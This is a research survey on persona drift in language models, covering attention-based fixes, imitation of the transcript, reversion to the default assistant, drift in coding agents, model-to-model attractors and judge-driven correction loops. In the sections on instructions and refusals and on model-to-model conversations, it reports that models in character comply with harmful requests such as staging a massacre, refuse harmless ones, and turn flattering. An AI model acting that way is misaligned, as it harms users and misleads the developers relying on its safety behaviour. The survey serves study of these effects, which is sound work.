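Li and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. In one, the software repeats the system prompt before some or all of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, leaves attention alone and changes the word probabilities. The model predicts each word w twice, with and without the system prompt s, and the program exaggerates the difference:

log p_new(w) = log p(w | h) + γ × [log p(w | h, s) − log p(w | h)]

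Here h is the conversation so far, including the reply up to this point, and γ is the strength. At γ = 1 this is ordinary prompting. Suppose a prompt asking for French raises the probability of "Oui" from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers that of "Yes" from 0.6 to 0.4, so "Yes" is still likelier. With γ = 2, "Oui" scores 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 and "Yes" scores 0.6 × (2/3)² = 0.27. After the program rescales the scores, "Oui" is more than three times as likely as "Yes".

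Any of these methods can make a model obedient and stupid if the setting is strong enough. To measure the damage, the researchers inserted questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, partway through the conversations. All three methods lost accuracy as they improved adherence to the prompt. Split-softmax had the best trade-off overall, though at mild settings it only matched repetition. With the methods set to cost about the same on MMLU, a drop of around 0.5, they did well at different times:

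| Method | Early in the conversation | Late in the conversation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | Very strong in the first round | Weak | Two predictions per word |
| Split-softmax | Better than repetition | Behind repetition | Access to the network's internals |
| Repeating the system prompt | Behind split-softmax | Best | Space in the context window |

Guidance probably fades because it only amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the system prompt. When the conversation history largely determines the next word, those predictions are nearly the same, so there is little to amplify. Repeating the prompt avoids this problem because it puts a fresh copy near the end of the context. The comparison used only five system prompts, one from each category, so the ranking could change with others.

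### Instruction-Guided Attention and other successors

Later researchers kept the aim of split-softmax but changed how the boost depends on the share. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, introduced Instruction-Guided Attention, which computes attention over the instruction and over the rest of the context separately and then mixes the two outputs:

a = c × a_instruction + (1 − c) × a_context

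The instruction and the rest of the conversation have separate softmaxes. With c set to 0.6, the instruction always gets 60% of the attention, however long the conversation is. If its share was originally 4%, this multiplies its weights by 15 and the others by 0.42, a much larger change than in the split-softmax example.

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler method, InstABoost, which adds a constant B to the instruction's scores before the softmax. This multiplies the odds of attention landing on the instruction by e^B. If B is 1.79, e^B is 6, and a share of 0.04 becomes 0.20, as with split-softmax. The methods differ when the original share drops further:

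| Share before the change | Split-softmax (k = 0.5) | InstABoost (B = 1.79) | Instruction-Guided Attention (c = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

The share therefore keeps falling under a constant boost. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) adjusts the boost as the model writes and lets the user mark which parts of the prompt to emphasise.

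Robinette and colleagues tested their method, Instruction-Guided Attention, on conversations in which every reply followed an instruction until one broke it shortly before the final question. With Gemma2 27B, an open Google model, the method raised average compliance from 46% to 83%, compared with 78% for repeating the instruction after a bad reply. With the smaller Gemma 7B, it reduced compliance from 57% to 41%, mainly because the model often evaded the question. When the researchers raised c to 0.8, the automatic checker counted as a success a Gemma 7B answer that began with "Indeed", as instructed, and then repeated "exorbit" more than twenty times.

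The theory behind InstABoost describes the instruction and the context as competing sets of rules, with attention determining which set the model follows. According to a later version of the paper, too strong a boost can suppress parts of the context that the model needs for its task. When the model plays Oskar, a boost strong enough to guarantee curt answers might also make it overlook that the woman across the table has just lost her husband.

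### Does attention decay cause drift?

The original evidence shows that attention to the prompt and adherence to it both decline over the same kind of conversation. Li and colleagues reported this only as a co-occurrence and offered a causal link as a hypothesis. They measured drift on the 70B model, but the published graph of attention to the prompt, π(t), comes from a single attention head of the 7B model. Other heads may behave differently, and a different head may matter for speaking French.

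The success of split-softmax is better evidence because it comes from an intervention. It shows that increasing attention to the prompt makes the model follow it more closely. But this would probably help no matter what had weakened the prompt's effect, so the result doesn't show that falling attention was the original cause.

*@skills (2026)* summarises research showing that models use the beginning and end of a long context most reliably and the middle least reliably. A system prompt sits at the beginning, so models should use it more reliably than a rule the user mentions in round 30. Distance from the system prompt also does not easily explain drift that starts early, as it can in coding sessions, or persona changes that depend on the user's latest message.

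Persona drift also occurs in models newer than those in the 2024 experiments. Leins and colleagues found it in GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 over conversations of 28 messages, in which the models played students with ADHD. They describe the pattern as compatible with attention decay but did not measure attention. They also point to earlier studies in which models could still describe their persona correctly when asked directly, even as it faded from their behaviour in free conversation. Those models could evidently still read the prompt, so a theory of drift has to explain why the prompt lost influence over their free conversation but not over their answers to direct questions.

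### Imitation of the recent transcript

A rival explanation is that the model imitates the recent transcript, including its own replies. If a few replies slip into the default assistant style, the most likely next reply is in the same style, even if the network attends to the system prompt as much as before. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* uses the term "context pollution" for errors and stylistic habits that spread from a model's earlier replies to later ones.

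To separate the effect of imitation from that of distance, Robinette and colleagues kept the conversation length nearly the same and changed only the past replies. They tested 28 simple instructions, such as starting each reply with a certain word or never using the letter "q". They put the instruction in the first user message and filled the conversation with ready-made questions and answers. They edited every past answer to follow the instruction in one version and to break it in another, and left the answers unchanged in a third. The average lengths differed by less than 4%. The table shows the percentage of final replies that followed the instruction after 10 and 50 rounds.

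| Model | Past replies obeyed | Past replies unedited | Past replies disobeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 67.9 → 62.9 | 38.6 → 34.6 | 16.1 → 13.6 |
| Gemma2 27B | 77.1 → 63.6 | 70.0 → 56.1 | 54.6 → 42.5 |
| Llama3 8B | 70.7 → 65.4 | 46.8 → 37.9 | 30.4 → 11.8 |
| Llama3 70B | 83.2 → 77.5 | 62.5 → 49.3 | 58.9 → 16.1 |

The content of the past replies made a large difference in all four models, and distance can't explain that difference. Over the extra 40 rounds, Llama3 70B lost about 6 points when the past replies were obedient and 43 points when they were not. Gemma2 27B was an exception. It lost between 12 and 14 points in all three versions, so length seems to have had an effect of its own.

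The experiment also varied how often the instruction appeared. For instructions about style, Llama3 70B complied 58% of the time after 50 rounds with no instruction anywhere, because the past replies set the example. It complied 28% of the time with the instruction at the start and unedited replies, and 30% when every user message repeated the instruction but every past reply ignored it. In that last version, the instruction was also in the final message, right before the model's answer, so it's hard to see how attention decay alone could produce this result.

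The two causes can also combine. In the test with a single bad reply, the model wrote several more replies of its own before the final question. Gemma2 27B followed style instructions 84% of the time in 10-round conversations, but only 9% at 25 rounds and 2% at 50. The bad reply was equally recent in each case, and most of the earlier replies had followed the instructions. The model may be able to recover from a slip when the instruction is nearby, but adopt the slip as its new pattern when the instruction is far back. Llama3 70B was barely affected, and still complied 85% of the time at 50 rounds.

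These experiments used models from 2024 and put the instructions in user messages instead of a system prompt. The editors also wrote the bad replies, whereas in real drift the model produces its own. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* partly fills this gap by replaying conversations with replies the models had written themselves removed, but the average benefit was small and the tasks were not role-play. The relabelling experiment by Luo and Laban is closer to personas. Relabelling left the wording and order of the messages unchanged, so distance is unlikely to explain the reduced drift. Imitation can explain it, because a model is less likely to copy its partner's lines when the labels distinguish them from its own.

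### Requirements last longer than prohibitions

Results for newer models are mixed. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in a scripted debugging session. In the second round, the model read a file with three formatting requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. Between rounds 5 and 25, Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time, but its compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 20%.

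Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution. Imitation is another explanation, because the model can copy the incident number from every earlier reply, whereas obeying a ban leaves nothing to copy. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the two. However, a result from another model, Nemotron Super 120B, favours imitation. Its compliance with a rule to begin each reply with "STATUS:" rose from 57% at round 5 to 100% from round 10 onwards. Copying earlier replies could explain this rise, whereas attention dilution would be expected to cause a fall.

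Other details fit neither explanation neatly. Adding about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools increased violations, so Gamage tested two models with neutral descriptions that were at least as long. The neutral text accounted for 38% of the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. Length was therefore the smaller factor, but tool descriptions are also not past replies that a model could imitate. The contrast between requirements and prohibitions is also based on only a few rules. Mistral mostly continued to avoid headings and the first person, and only the bans on bullet points and code blocks failed badly.

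If the contrast holds for characters, a profile describing what Oskar does should keep its influence longer than one describing what he avoids. Unlike "never rambles", the line "Answers in one or two short sentences" produces an example of the described behavior in every reply. Nobody has tested this directly on personas.

### The executive-control argument

*Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025) traces the weakness to the architecture. People can keep to a task by suppressing a stronger habit, an ability psychologists call executive control. The standard test is the Stroop task, in which a person sees the word "red" printed in blue and has to name the ink colour, suppressing the habit of reading the word. People do this accurately even on long lists.

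Language models became less accurate at the Stroop task, which involves naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, as the lists of words grew longer. Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reports that GPT-4o named 91% of mismatched colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. The researchers found similar results with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models still read the words almost perfectly and named the colours well when word and ink matched, so list length alone does not explain the errors. Patel and colleagues conclude that the network fails to increase its control as interference builds up. In an example from PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the Stroop task from an image without any instructions but then got three of the ten colours wrong, much like the models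 that could describe their persona but no longer acted it out.

For a model playing Oskar, the default assistant manner would be the habit, and staying in character would be the task that needs control. This would explain why a fading character so often gives way to the assistant's voice rather than a random one. This is only an analogy, because the experiments used pictures of word lists and contained no conversation, system prompt or character.

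Patel and colleagues also regard the limitation as fundamental to transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. But at least one transformer, Gemma 4 31B, did not show it at the lengths Gamage tested. It broke a rule in only two of 363 trials, even at round 25 and with the extra tool descriptions in its context. Gamage could not determine why.

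## How personas change over long conversations

A persona can drift in two opposite directions. Oskar may lose his dry manner over a hundred rounds and end up sounding like the default assistant, which is called reversion. A model with no assigned role can start as the default assistant and, some way into a job, begin to talk like someone with tastes, moods and a favourite programming language. People often confuse the two because in both cases the model no longer sounds as it did at the start, but a remedy for one can make the other worse. For example, "You are an AI assistant and have no preferences" is a sensible reminder for a coding agent that has begun to talk about its tastes, but it would remove what is left of Oskar's persona.

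### Eight characters over a hundred rounds

The eight-round self-chats that made persona drift well known were too short to show what a fading character eventually becomes. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran conversations of 102 rounds. They assigned eight film and television characters, including the vain hunter Gaston, the office manager Michael Scott and the vampire Lestat, to seven models: a small and a large version each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each character had two kinds of conversation. In one, an interviewer asked about childhood, work and favourite books. In the other, the user's messages were real requests that people had sent to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon.

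Running a new 102-round conversation for every test question would have cost far too much, so the researchers cut the finished dialogues short and put the test questions after the cuts. For a dialogue of t rounds and n cuts, the cuts fall at

k_i = ⌊i × t / (n − 1)⌋, for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1

With t = 102 and n = 10, this gives 0, 11, 22, 34 and so on up to 102.

In the dialogues themselves, the judge model's scores for knowledge, style and staying in character all declined. The decline became statistically significant only in the last rounds of the interviews, but it was significant by round 7 of the task conversations, where the scores never recovered. The difference between interviews and task conversations remained when the researchers compared dialogues with the same number of tokens, so length does not explain it. A more likely explanation is that a question about Gaston's childhood prompts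 the model to answer as Gaston, while a request for a shortbread recipe prompts the kind of answer that post-training has taught the default assistant to give.

The test questions showed the loss earlier. The judge compared the models' answers about the character's life and expertise with reference answers. At every later point tested, it preferred the models' answers less often than when the history was empty, after both interviews and tasks. So an interview can still read well after the model has begun to lose its grasp of the character.

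As the characters faded, they became more like the default assistant rather than simply getting worse. Their answers to questions that measure the Big Five personality traits moved away from the character's established profile and towards the answers the same model gave with no persona. The researchers also looked for words that distinguished the characters' replies from the default assistant's. At the start, "Magnificent" marked Gaston's replies and "As an AI" marked the assistant's. Over the conversation, the character's words became rarer and the assistant's more common, and by the end there were 41% fewer distinguishing patterns. If the model had only been getting worse, it would have lost Gaston's vocabulary without picking up the assistant's.

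Larger models stayed in character better, though even the largest declined. Across three size classes (small open models, large open models and Gemini), each step up reduced the decline on character questions by about 18 points (95% confidence interval 13 to 23). However, the user's messages did not depend on the model's replies, and the requests jumped from Haitian politics to cat breeds to sleep paralysis. A real tutoring session stays on one subject, and the student reacts to the tutor, so a persona might fade faster or more slowly there.

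### Instructions and refusals

As a persona fades, the model's behavior changes as well as its voice. At the start of a conversation, the models did worse on ordinary tasks with a persona than without one. They also complied with more harmful requests and, oddly, refused more harmless ones.

As the interviews went on, answers to general instructions improved until they matched the no-persona model's. After task conversations, quality rose at first and then fell, with or without a persona. These scores are weak evidence, because the judge and the human marker agreed only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.12). Part of the reason is that two answers were often equally good. In a stricter test, a program checked requirements such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. Scores on this test showed no clear trend after interviews and fell steadily after tasks. The no-persona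 model's scores fell too, so some of the late convergence comes from that model getting worse.

The refusal results are much more reliable, since the judge and human agreed on them almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.96). Models in character refused more harmful requests as the conversation went on, and eventually refused about as many as the default assistant or more. The larger Gemma model, playing Lestat, answered a question about how to kill someone painfully when the conversation history was empty, but refused after 102 rounds of interview. Refusals of harmless requests rose after interviews and fell after task conversations. Playing Mary Sibley, a schemer from a drama about witchcraft, the same model at first helped to stage a massacre for a television show, but refused 102 rounds later.

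A developer who counts only refusals of harmful requests can therefore mistake reversion for an improvement in safety. Reversion also makes a safety test of a character with no conversation history a poor predictor of how that character will behave at round 100.

### When the software drops the persona

Sometimes a character reverts because the persona prompt is missing. In February 2026, an always-on personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting as if Paul were somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that the character had been crowded out by a long run of "heartbeats", automatic messages that regularly tell the agent to check for work. But in 46 tests with the persona prompt in place, including an exact replay of the incident, the agent stayed in character every time. The fault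 was in the software, which sent the persona prompt when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed, even though the full conversation history was still there.

Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault on purpose. After between 1 and 15 heartbeats, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions without the persona prompt and in none of 20 with it. One heartbeat was enough, and more did not raise the failure rate. When a conversation between Paul and a person replaced the heartbeats, the agent did not treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. Recent text in Paul's voice could apparently maintain the persona for a while, which is consistent with the model imitating the transcript. Putting the prompt back restored Paul in 10 of 10 sessions.

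Some failures were not visible in ordinary conversation. When the greeting no longer mentioned Paul by name, ten agents without the prompt chatted normally, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked directly. Other agents first denied being Paul, then returned to normal conversation after the user objected. Only 1 of these 18 agents answered the direct question as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 that still had the prompt. This comparison uses a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the markers disagreed, but the original scheme gave similar results, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. The experiments covered only one model and one character, but they are a good reason to check what the software actually sends before blaming the model.

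### The default assistant in long coding sessions

The most detailed evidence on drift away from the default assistant comes from people's working sessions with coding agents. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions from 29 donors. Of the sessions, 32 were in Anthropic's Claude Code and 25 in OpenAI's Codex CLI. The shortest had 28 user messages and the longest 2,484.

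To test a session without disturbing it, the researchers copied the context at a chosen point, added a probe question to the copy, recorded the answer and threw the copy away. A line before the question asked the model to set the coding task aside. The five main probes included the model's favourite programming language and whether it ever gets tired of helping with bugs. A judge model scored each answer from 0, for an unhedged personal claim, to 3, for the careful answer of an assistant that disclaims preferences. Since any long context might change the answers, the same probe also went to the model after meaningless filler text of the same length and layout. The drift gap is the difference between the two:

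Δ = mean score after filler − mean score after the real session

Ding and colleagues ran 23 models from ten organisations on one long session, in which the agent had taken 9,643 steps, and took snapshots at twelve points for all but one model. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23. Neither the maker of a model nor its status as a reasoning model predicted the size of the gap. Six of the results show the range:

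| Model | After filler | After the real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Llama and Opus 4.1 have nearly the same gap for opposite reasons. Llama kept the assistant's manner after the real session, while Opus 4.1 hardly showed it even after filler, so the real session could reduce it only slightly.

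Almost no model showed a gap on questions of plain fact, such as the capital of France, and the gap was small on questions such as "Who are you?" The models mostly continued to describe themselves as AI systems, but they had become more likely to state tastes and feelings.

The model changes its manner soon after the context fills with real work and then stays that way, so the default persona does not seem to wear away gradually. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step, while Sonnet 4.6 had almost none at step 5 and 0.68 at step 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and later shrank slightly. The main tests used a window of about 30,000 characters, which might have hidden a gradual increase, but full-length contexts gave the same flat pattern. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work had nearly the same effect as the real one.

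Context compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary, did not reliably undo the change. Over 169 compactions the gap changed by an average of −0.03, which is within the 0.08 of zero that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no effect.

The measured size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, tested on all 57 sessions, the main judge (another Claude model) measured an average gap of 0.17. Estimates from judges in five model families ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, with a consensus of 0.04, about 1% of the scale. The judges agreed more closely on which models drift more. In September 2026 the researchers added newer models, which had gaps of 1.20 for Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

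Ding and colleagues also found a change using a test that needs no judge, in which they asked for a single command with no introduction. Sonnet 4.6 typically wrote nearly seven times as much after the main session as after filler. Opus 4.1, which the judge had scored as stable, wrote nearly eight times as much, while Haiku 4.5, one of the models it had scored as drifting most, wrote only a little more than twice as much. The two measures rank these models differently, though they ought to rank them similarly if one underlying personality were shifting. Ding and colleagues say explicitly that they measure the manner of a model's replies. Their results do not show that a model has an inner self, or that such a self has changed.

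All 23 models also read a transcript that Claude had written. For a model from another company, the gap therefore measures how far it adopts Claude's style. How these models drift in their own conversations remains largely untested. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracks activations instead of wording, found that models stayed stable in coding conversations and drifted mainly in therapy-like and philosophical ones.

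### One reminder and its placebos

Ding and colleagues tried to reverse the shift with a single insertion of about 78 tokens. They reminded the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and gave one example reply consisting only of a command. Scores rose almost to the maximum on nearly all models. With Sonnet 5, the effect was still strong about a hundred messages later, whereas that of a reminder of the session's original goal wore off.

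The researchers also tried placebos, which kept the shape of the exchange but filled it with matter unrelated to the persona. In ten sessions with Sonnet 5, the average scores were:

| Inserted before the probe | Mean score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo about converting units | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Persona reminder with an example | 2.91 |
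| The reminder's instructions twice, without an example | 2.99 |

Part of the reminder's benefit evidently comes from inserting any short, disciplined exchange. Replies followed four strict output formats, which the reminder never mentions, 82% of the time with no insertion, 90% with the reminder and 89% with a placebo. The reminder's extra gain on the persona probes is real but less impressive than it looks, because the reminder tells the model to disclaim preferences that the judge counts as drift. It also raised Opus 4.1's score to 2.77, compared with 0.88 after filler, so in that case it imposed a new manner instead of restoring the original one.

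### Where conversations between models settle

When two models talk to each other, no person brings them back to a task, and each one's habits become part of the other's context. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. They used an embedding model to turn each reply into a vector, then subtracted the average for the topic so that only differences in manner and position remained. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies began close to those of other models and moved towards a region typical of that model, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. Attractors also appeared when neither side had a position to defend, and repeated runs reached similar regions.

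In 2025 Anthropic described conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. More than 90% of them moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols. One proposed explanation is that each reply is slightly more enthusiastic than the one before it. If so, a bias too small to notice in one reply can determine how a long conversation ends.

In mixed pairs, each model pulled on the other. Let s_A and s_B be the final replies of models A and B when each debates itself, and m_A the final reply of A when it debates B. The pull on A is

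α = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

A value of 0 means A has not moved towards B's usual endpoint, and 1 means A has reached it. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Across 17 pairs, the partners ended 24% closer together than when each debated itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ended slightly further apart.

Random variation alone would produce a positive α, because an unusual endpoint in one run makes the next run look like a move back towards the other models. The models also moved off the line between the two endpoints, by around 0.8 of the distance between them, so a mixed debate is not a simple average of its participants.

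Both style and assigned opinions can change over a long conversation. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too, while partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften whichever position they had to argue, and a GPT model that had to oppose a proposal could end up supporting it. Grok, however, kept an extreme position throughout.

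### Self-description and behaviour

Models can still describe a persona that has faded from their behaviour. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Stable Personas* using a method from clinical psychology. They gave seven models personas with weak, moderate or strong signs of ADHD and had each persona talk about its working day with a neutral listener. At turns 6, 12 and 18, each model filled in a self-report questionnaire in persona, scored from 0 to 36. Three judge models that had not seen the persona prompt filled in the observer version.

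Personas with strong ADHD rated themselves at 28.2 at turn 6 and 28.4 at turn 18, while the observers' rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The observers' rating fell most for GPT 5.1 (5.5 points) and least for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.6 points). Agreement among the judges also fell as the text grew longer, from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, where 1 is perfect agreement.

*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with five models, suggests that the change may depend on how the conversation is structured. Simulated students talked about school for nine rounds, and the judges rated each block of three rounds separately. In free conversation, the observed ADHD scores of the strong personas fell by 4.0 points. They fell by only 0.1 when the partner used fixed questions that kept returning to lectures, group work and homework.

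The fixed questions may have reminded the model of its persona, or they may only have given it more chances to express that persona. Once the conversation moves to weekend plans, a student has less chance to describe losing track of a lecture, and an observer can score only what is in the text. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the model forgot its persona. Leins and colleagues suggest that training may add to the decline because it rewards models for socially desirable answers, and restless inattention is seldom socially desirable.

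The models' self-ratings were unreliable even at the start of a conversation. When the prompt said only "You are a student", the models rated their own ADHD at 18.2, as high as the personas with moderate ADHD did, but judge models that read their accounts of a school day rated it at 4.4. The judges' ratings have better support, because their averages agreed at 0.95 with the ratings five psychologists gave to 20 accounts of a working day. However, those accounts were single texts, and the judges were not checked against psychologists on the later parts of a conversation, where they agreed less with each other.

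The agents that had lost the Paul prompt showed the reverse pattern, conversing normally and giving the wrong answer only when someone asked who they were. Judging their ordinary conversation would not have revealed the problem, just as a questionnaire would not have revealed the fading students, so a test of persona drift should include both methods.

### Drift and justified development

Characters are also supposed to change. If the widow in the café has talked for an hour about her husband's boat, Oskar ought to be gentler with her by the end. A measure that only compares late answers with early ones will count this as drift. Luo and Laban, for example, asked simulated clients about their concerns, emotions and motives before an advice session and again at points during it. They computed

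drift = 1 − cos(E(A_0), E(A_t))

where A_0 is the answer before the session, A_t is the answer at turn t, and E turns an answer into a vector. An anxious client who has received good advice and calmed down would score as having drifted. This doesn't spoil their comparison of two transcript formats, since clients had the same reasons to change in both, but the score for a single conversation is hard to interpret.

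Comparing replies with a fixed profile is also difficult when the profile describes a character who changes. The prompt that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used for Lestat describes him as selfish in his early years and more compassionate later. A judge who reads a kind reply from Lestat in round 80 has to decide whether to compare it with the earlier or the later Lestat.

The direction of a change can help show whether a persona is reverting to the default assistant. Nothing that happens to an eighteenth-century vampire would teach him to say "As an AI", so a growing share of such phrases is good evidence of reversion. A gentler tone is harder to classify because the default assistant is gentle too, so it helps to check whether something in the conversation caused it. Ding and colleagues found that coding sessions from unrelated work shifted the models' manner about as much as sessions from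 related work, so no particular event in a session can have justified the change.

The same method would work for Oskar. A researcher could copy the conversation, swap the hour with the widow for an equally long talk about ferry timetables, and ask both versions the same probe questions. If he is gentler only in the version with the widow, he changed because of his talk with her. He has reverted if he is equally gentle after the timetables and offers the stranger five tips for coping with grief.

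## Reminders and corrections during a conversation

A developer who finds Oskar giving tips for coping with grief can correct him without restarting the conversation. One way is reinjection, in which the software inserts the full persona description into the context before the next reply. Another is a short reminder telling the model only to keep to the persona in its system prompt. The software can send either on a fixed schedule, such as every ten rounds, whether or not the character has changed.

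In an automated correction loop, a judge model scores the latest replies and a program compares the scores with a target. If the gap is large enough, the program inserts a correction for the next reply, and a few messages later the judge scores again. The formula for a reply gains one term:

r_t = f(p, h_(t−1), c_t, u_t)

Here c_t is the correction, which is empty for most replies. With a fixed schedule, c_t depends only on the position in the conversation. In a loop, the program can use the scores to decide when to insert a correction, what to write in it, or both.

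### Five interventions compared

In September 2026, Leins and colleagues tested these uses of the scores against fixed schedules. In each 28-message conversation, a simulated student with strong or moderate signs of ADHD told a friend about the school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played the student, and DeepSeek always played the friend. The researchers tested two intensities and six conditions, and repeated each combination 25 times per student model, for a total of 1,200 conversations.

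After every four messages, the same four models acted as judges. They saw only those messages, without the persona prompt, and rated the student from 0 to 3 on each of 18 items from a clinical questionnaire. The researchers averaged the judges' ratings for each item and added the averages to get a total from 0 to 54.

The scheduled interventions came after the second, fourth and sixth of the seven checkpoints. The triggered ones could come after any checkpoint from the second to the sixth, whenever the student's total score had moved about 4.3 points or more from its value at the first checkpoint. In both cases the model saw the inserted text for only one reply, and the friend never saw it.

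| Condition | First score | Last score | Cut in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, scheduled | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, scheduled | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Behaviour-specific instruction, triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column shows how fast the scores fell from the second checkpoint onwards. They fell by 2.39 points per checkpoint without intervention and by 0.32 with behaviour-specific instructions.

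Intervening when drift was detected did not beat intervening on a fixed schedule (difference of 0.11 points per checkpoint, 95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.29). The triggered conditions also used more insertions, with a median of four full personas or five short reminders, compared with three on the schedule. A trigger acts only after the persona has drifted past the threshold, whereas a schedule can act earlier. A different threshold might work better.

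Reinjection slowed the decline by 0.28 points per checkpoint more than the short reminder did, but this advantage was not significant when each intensity was analyzed separately. For students with moderate ADHD, the short reminder was not significantly better than doing nothing. Leins and colleagues suggest that a general reminder may restore a strongly marked persona but gives too little guidance for a subtle one.

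### From item scores to an inserted instruction

In the behaviour-specific condition, a separate monitor model writes a new correction each time. It receives the persona, the last four messages and a table of the 18 items. The target for each item is the student's own rating at the first checkpoint.

Take an invented student, Mia, with strong ADHD. Her total has fallen from 30.0 to 21.5, well past the threshold. Four of her items look like this:

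| Item | Target | Current | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily distracted | 2.75 | 1.25 | −1.50 |
| Restless | 2.25 | 0.75 | −1.50 |
| Interrupts others | 2.00 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| Loses things | 2.00 | 2.50 | +0.50 |

In her last two replies, Mia described a group project in perfect order and twice mentioned a lost calculator. The monitor might write: "You are telling this too neatly. When your friend asks what happened next, start to answer, get distracted by a noise in the corridor, and jump to a new thought before you finish. Don't mention the calculator for now."

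The program inserts these sentences before Mia's next reply and then removes them, but the scattered reply they produced stays in the history, where the model can imitate it. Reinjection would have repeated all of Mia's symptoms, including the one she was already overdoing.

### How much the 87% figure shows

The monitor receives scores on the same 18 items that the judges later use to measure success. A correction that makes Mia interrupt will probably raise the judges' score, even if she is no more believable as a student. DeepSeek also wrote the corrections and was one of the judges. The panel's average was very consistent, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1, but Leins and colleagues did not compare these ratings with human ones. Scoring the same conversations with a different questionnaire, or with human observers, would be a stronger test.

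The behaviour-specific condition also differs from reinjection by adding the recent messages, the item scores, a freshly written text and a second model. The experiment didn't include a version of it on a fixed schedule, so it can't separate the effect of the content from that of the timing. A monitor that read the conversation without seeing any scores might have done nearly as well.

The 87% figure excludes the period up to the second checkpoint, before any intervention could have an effect. The students in the control condition lost about 20 points in all. At the fitted rate of 2.39 points per checkpoint, they lost about 12 points after the second checkpoint, so roughly 40% of the fall came before it. The students with behaviour-specific instructions lost 7.7 points, about 6 of them in the same early period, so their loss over the whole conversation was about 61% smaller than the control's.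 The corrections mostly kept the students at the level they had already fallen to, even though the targets came from the first checkpoint. A developer who measured the target before the conversation could start correcting sooner.

The loop's target is also only the model's own first performance, so if Mia begins as a caricature of ADHD, the loop will preserve the caricature. The trial is good evidence that specific instructions change a model's behaviour more than general ones, since the advantage was large and appeared at both intensities. It is much weaker evidence that specific instructions make the persona more faithful.

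### Goal reminders and a bounded level of drift

The reminders in this trial were adapted from a study with a more hopeful result, *Drift No More?*, in which Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift settles around a limited level instead of growing with every turn. In one task, a model played a customer of a shop or an airline, with a goal such as exchanging a keyboard, and the software restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. In the other, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns as three formal bullet points, while the user pushed for a chattier style and personal anecdotes.

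They measured drift by comparing the tested model with GPT-4.1:

D_t = Σ q_t(y) log [ q_t(y) / p_t(y) ], summed over all possible next tokens y

Here q_t is the tested model's probability for a token and p_t is GPT-4.1's, given the same conversation. If the two models agree completely, D_t is 0. In the customer dialogues, the divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range. Reminders lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%. For Llama 3.1 70B, they also raised a judge model's rating of the replies from 2.69 to 3.42 out of 5.

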